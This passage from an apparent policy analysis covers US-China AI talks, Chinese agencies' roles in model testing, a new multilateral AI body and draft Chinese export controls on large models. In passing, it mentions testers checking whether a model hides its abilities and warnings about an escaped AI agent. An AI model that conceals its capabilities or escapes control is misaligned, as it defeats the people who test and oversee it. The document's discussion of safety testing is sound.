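| Mandatory tests and standards for advanced models | CAC and the bodies under it | Runs the existing registration and testing system | Looks mainly inward and has focused on political content |
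| AI policy as a whole | NDRC | Reportedly coordinates the ministries; linked to several top leaders | Nobody outside knows how well the coordination works |
| The future of the science and its long-term effects | MOST | Advises the leadership through a party commission | Little direct part in domestic AI rules |
| Industrial uses and their standards | MIIT | Has technical institutes that write standards and test products | Covers applications more than overall policy |
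| International rules and organisations | Foreign ministry and the party's foreign affairs commission | Leads China's AI diplomacy | Does not write or enforce China's AI regulations |

Sheehan finds the same tension throughout the bureaucracy, where the people with the most experience of Americans often have little power, and powerful people often lack the experience or the wish to deal with foreigners. The CAC, for example, has close ties to the party leadership. It dealt with American technology companies in the early 2010s, when they still hoped to enter the Chinese market, and it still hosts the World Internet Conference. But as far as Sheehan knows, it has little experience of talking to foreign officials about technical or regulatory questions. He therefore suggests that the CAC could lead a working group on testing while someone else leads the delegation.

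Sheehan favoured the NDRC for that wider role, with the foreign ministry's arms control department as the likely alternative. That department coordinates AI policy within the ministry, and its head has the title of coordinator for AI affairs. Sheehan thought it would be a better choice than the North America department, which led for China in 2024. He also considered He Lifeng the most logical counterpart for Bessent, and He Lifeng did take that role.

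Sheehan's dilemma applies less to He Lifeng, who has both power and regular contact with Americans. He worked at the NDRC from 2014 to 2022, eventually as its head, and his protégé Zheng Shanjie runs it now. He also heads the office of the party commission for finance and the economy. But his authority over AI has limits. The CAC answers to a party commission under Cai Qi, who outranks him, and Ding Xuexiang, who also outranks him, has the NDRC and the party's science commission in his portfolio. A promise from He about how China tests its models would still need the support of people who do not work for him.

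### Agreeing to share a test

Such a promise could be hard to keep in the exchange of testing methods that Bessent proposed. The exchange might cover, for example, how to find out before release whether a model can break into a computer network.

He and Bessent could agree in an afternoon that both countries will explain their testing methods. They could also name the organisations that will take part and set a date. But neither man would know how long a model should have for each attempt, which tools it should get, or how testers can tell whether it is hiding what it can do.

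China's specialists work elsewhere. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models for this ability, CNCERT knows how real attacks unfold, and CAICT has experience testing companies' products. Their American counterpart would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department. The engineers could start with a model that anyone can download and an exercise on a fictional network, so neither side would need to hand over a method for attacking a real system. If one team reported that the model succeeded in 40 percent of attempts and the other reported 10 percent, they could usefully discuss the difference.

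Suppose the Chinese engineers then wanted every leading Chinese developer to use the improved test. The CAC could ask for the results when a company files a public chatbot, but this would not cover models that companies use only internally. TC260 could write the test into a national standard, but that would probably take a year or more, and the SAC would have to approve the project if the standard were mandatory. The AI Industry Alliance could add the test to its members' voluntary commitments much faster, but companies could ignore them. He might persuade the CAC to cooperate, but there is no published evidence that he could order it to.

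The exchange would therefore work best as the comparison of practices that Bessent described. Few agencies would have a reason to object, because neither country would need to change a rule, but officials could also easily forget the comparison after the meeting. Sheehan expects the most important AI safety measures to be those that each country takes by itself, and doubts that either will act because the other has promised to. He still thinks sharing approaches to testing can help both.

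Chinese officials may have just as much trouble working out whom to approach in Washington. Authority is divided there too, although American agencies argue in public far more often than Chinese ones. The Treasury leads the dialogue, but the testing institute belongs to Commerce. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, have differed over limits on chips. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that cooperation might move slowly at the federal level and that his state could go first.

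### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Governments other than the United States can also discuss AI with China through the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and the Chinese government suggested basing it there. By July 2026 China had founded the organization, with 29 other countries as signatories.

China sponsors the organisation and gave it a broad mandate to coordinate AI governance, promote cooperation on technology and help developing countries benefit from AI. This breadth helps China recruit members, since a ministry in a poorer country might join for training or access to computing power without any particular interest in the risk of losing control of AI. But it does not guarantee that safety specialists' concerns will be on the agenda. The organisation has no known power to inspect models, and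 it is unclear how many signatories have completed their domestic procedures or what staff it has.

It fits a position Chinese officials also take in the talks with Washington. Guo wanted the United Nations to have the central role in AI governance. In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said China and the United States should jointly discuss global rules and standards, according to Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian likewise wanted more countries to have a voice. The American government is unlikely to join such an effort, since Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

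The organisation also makes it less clear who speaks for China. The foreign ministry leads multilateral AI diplomacy, while He Lifeng leads the talks with Bessent. A British official who met Chinese diplomats at the new organisation could not assume that they knew what He Lifeng had discussed with Bessent, or that the CAC had agreed to what was said in either set of talks.

### Controls on exporting AI

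The commerce ministry, which announced the first AI session under the trade talks, is also preparing rules that could limit what Chinese experts may share. On 16 October 2026, it and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list. The draft would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The ministries allowed a month for comments, so the final rules may differ.

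Large AI models are among the technologies that would need a licence. The control would cover a model's weights, source code, architecture and training methods if it reached any one of three thresholds:

| Threshold | Chinese models in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ calculations in training | No released model; the largest used about a fifth of this |
| At least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model | Four, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 |
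| A place in the world's top ten in public evaluations | Uncertain, because the ministries name no ranking |

The third threshold is the hardest to predict. A model could qualify through its overall performance, how often people use it, how efficiently its developer trained it or how safe it is. A model could therefore need an export licence because it was among the ten safest in the world.

The commerce ministry has said that the rules do not cover technology available through open weights or publications, so they would not recall models that are already public. A company with a very large model nearly ready therefore has a reason to publish it before the final rules take effect, perhaps with less testing than it had planned.

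It is less clear what would happen to open models after that. The draft has no clear rule on whether uploading weights for anyone to download counts as an export. But the ministry immediately introduced a temporary registration system, and its form has a question about exports without a contract. According to ChinaTalk, this may refer to open-source releases and to code that companies share within a group.

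If the final rules do cover such releases, licensing officials could stop a developer from publishing the weights of a dangerous model, a power that no Chinese safety body clearly has. But the controls have other purposes, which ChinaTalk divides into protecting intellectual property and protecting state security. An official could refuse a licence for a harmless model that contained a valuable training method, or approve a dangerous one because there was no threshold for severe harm.

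For safety researchers, the effect would depend on what they wanted to send abroad:

- **Published tests.** A benchmark that is already on the internet should remain available, because the ministry exempts public technology.
- **Unreleased models.** A Chinese developer might need a licence before it gave a foreign institute the weights of a large new model for testing. It could perhaps let the institute question the model over the internet instead, but testers without the weights cannot examine how the model works inside.
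- **Detection and security tools.** The draft includes detectors of AI-generated content and some cyber capabilities. An institute that wanted to share a private detector with a foreign partner would have to check the rules first.

This would affect the most useful part of the exchange Bessent proposed. Chinese engineers could still explain how they test a model before release, but they might need the commerce ministry's permission to let American engineers repeat the test on the model.

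### Distrust and chips

Some analysts would consider the choice of Chinese lead minor. Chris McGuire, formerly of the US National Security Council, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can bear, according to VOA's report on the incident channel. The United States is ahead in AI, he says, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. On this view, Bessent and He could tell each other very little even if their dialogue were well organised.

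The two governments' behaviour gives him a good deal of support. After the Washington summit, Trump said he did not want to open American AI to China because the United States was leading. In Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, Bessent accuses Chinese developers of stealing from American models by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Bessent told the same congressional committee that he is the person who manages the relationship with China on AI.

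In the newest restrictions on chips, the Commerce Department moved on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. Mint reports that Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Each country has therefore given an economic ministry a part in both the AI dialogue and the controls on technology. Officials with both roles can see how the two subjects affect each other, but their counterparts have good reason to suspect that questions about safety are also attempts to learn about capabilities.

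China sent nearly all the right agencies to the 2024 Geneva talks, which still led to nothing, further evidence that organisation is not enough. The 2026 dialogue has a narrower base in the trade talks, but both presidents have given it more attention. Trump and Xi still met as planned after the new chip rule and discussed AI, so distrust has limited what the two sides share but has not stopped them from talking.

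Institutional design matters more for the incident channel than for the rest of the dialogue. A warning about an escaped agent need not reveal how anyone trained it, and both countries would gain from knowing that a hospital's failure was an accident. Even rivals could agree on this, but a warning would be of little use if it reached a trade official who did not know which engineer to call. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when tensions are high, provided both governments can trust each other to protect the sensitive information they receive through it.
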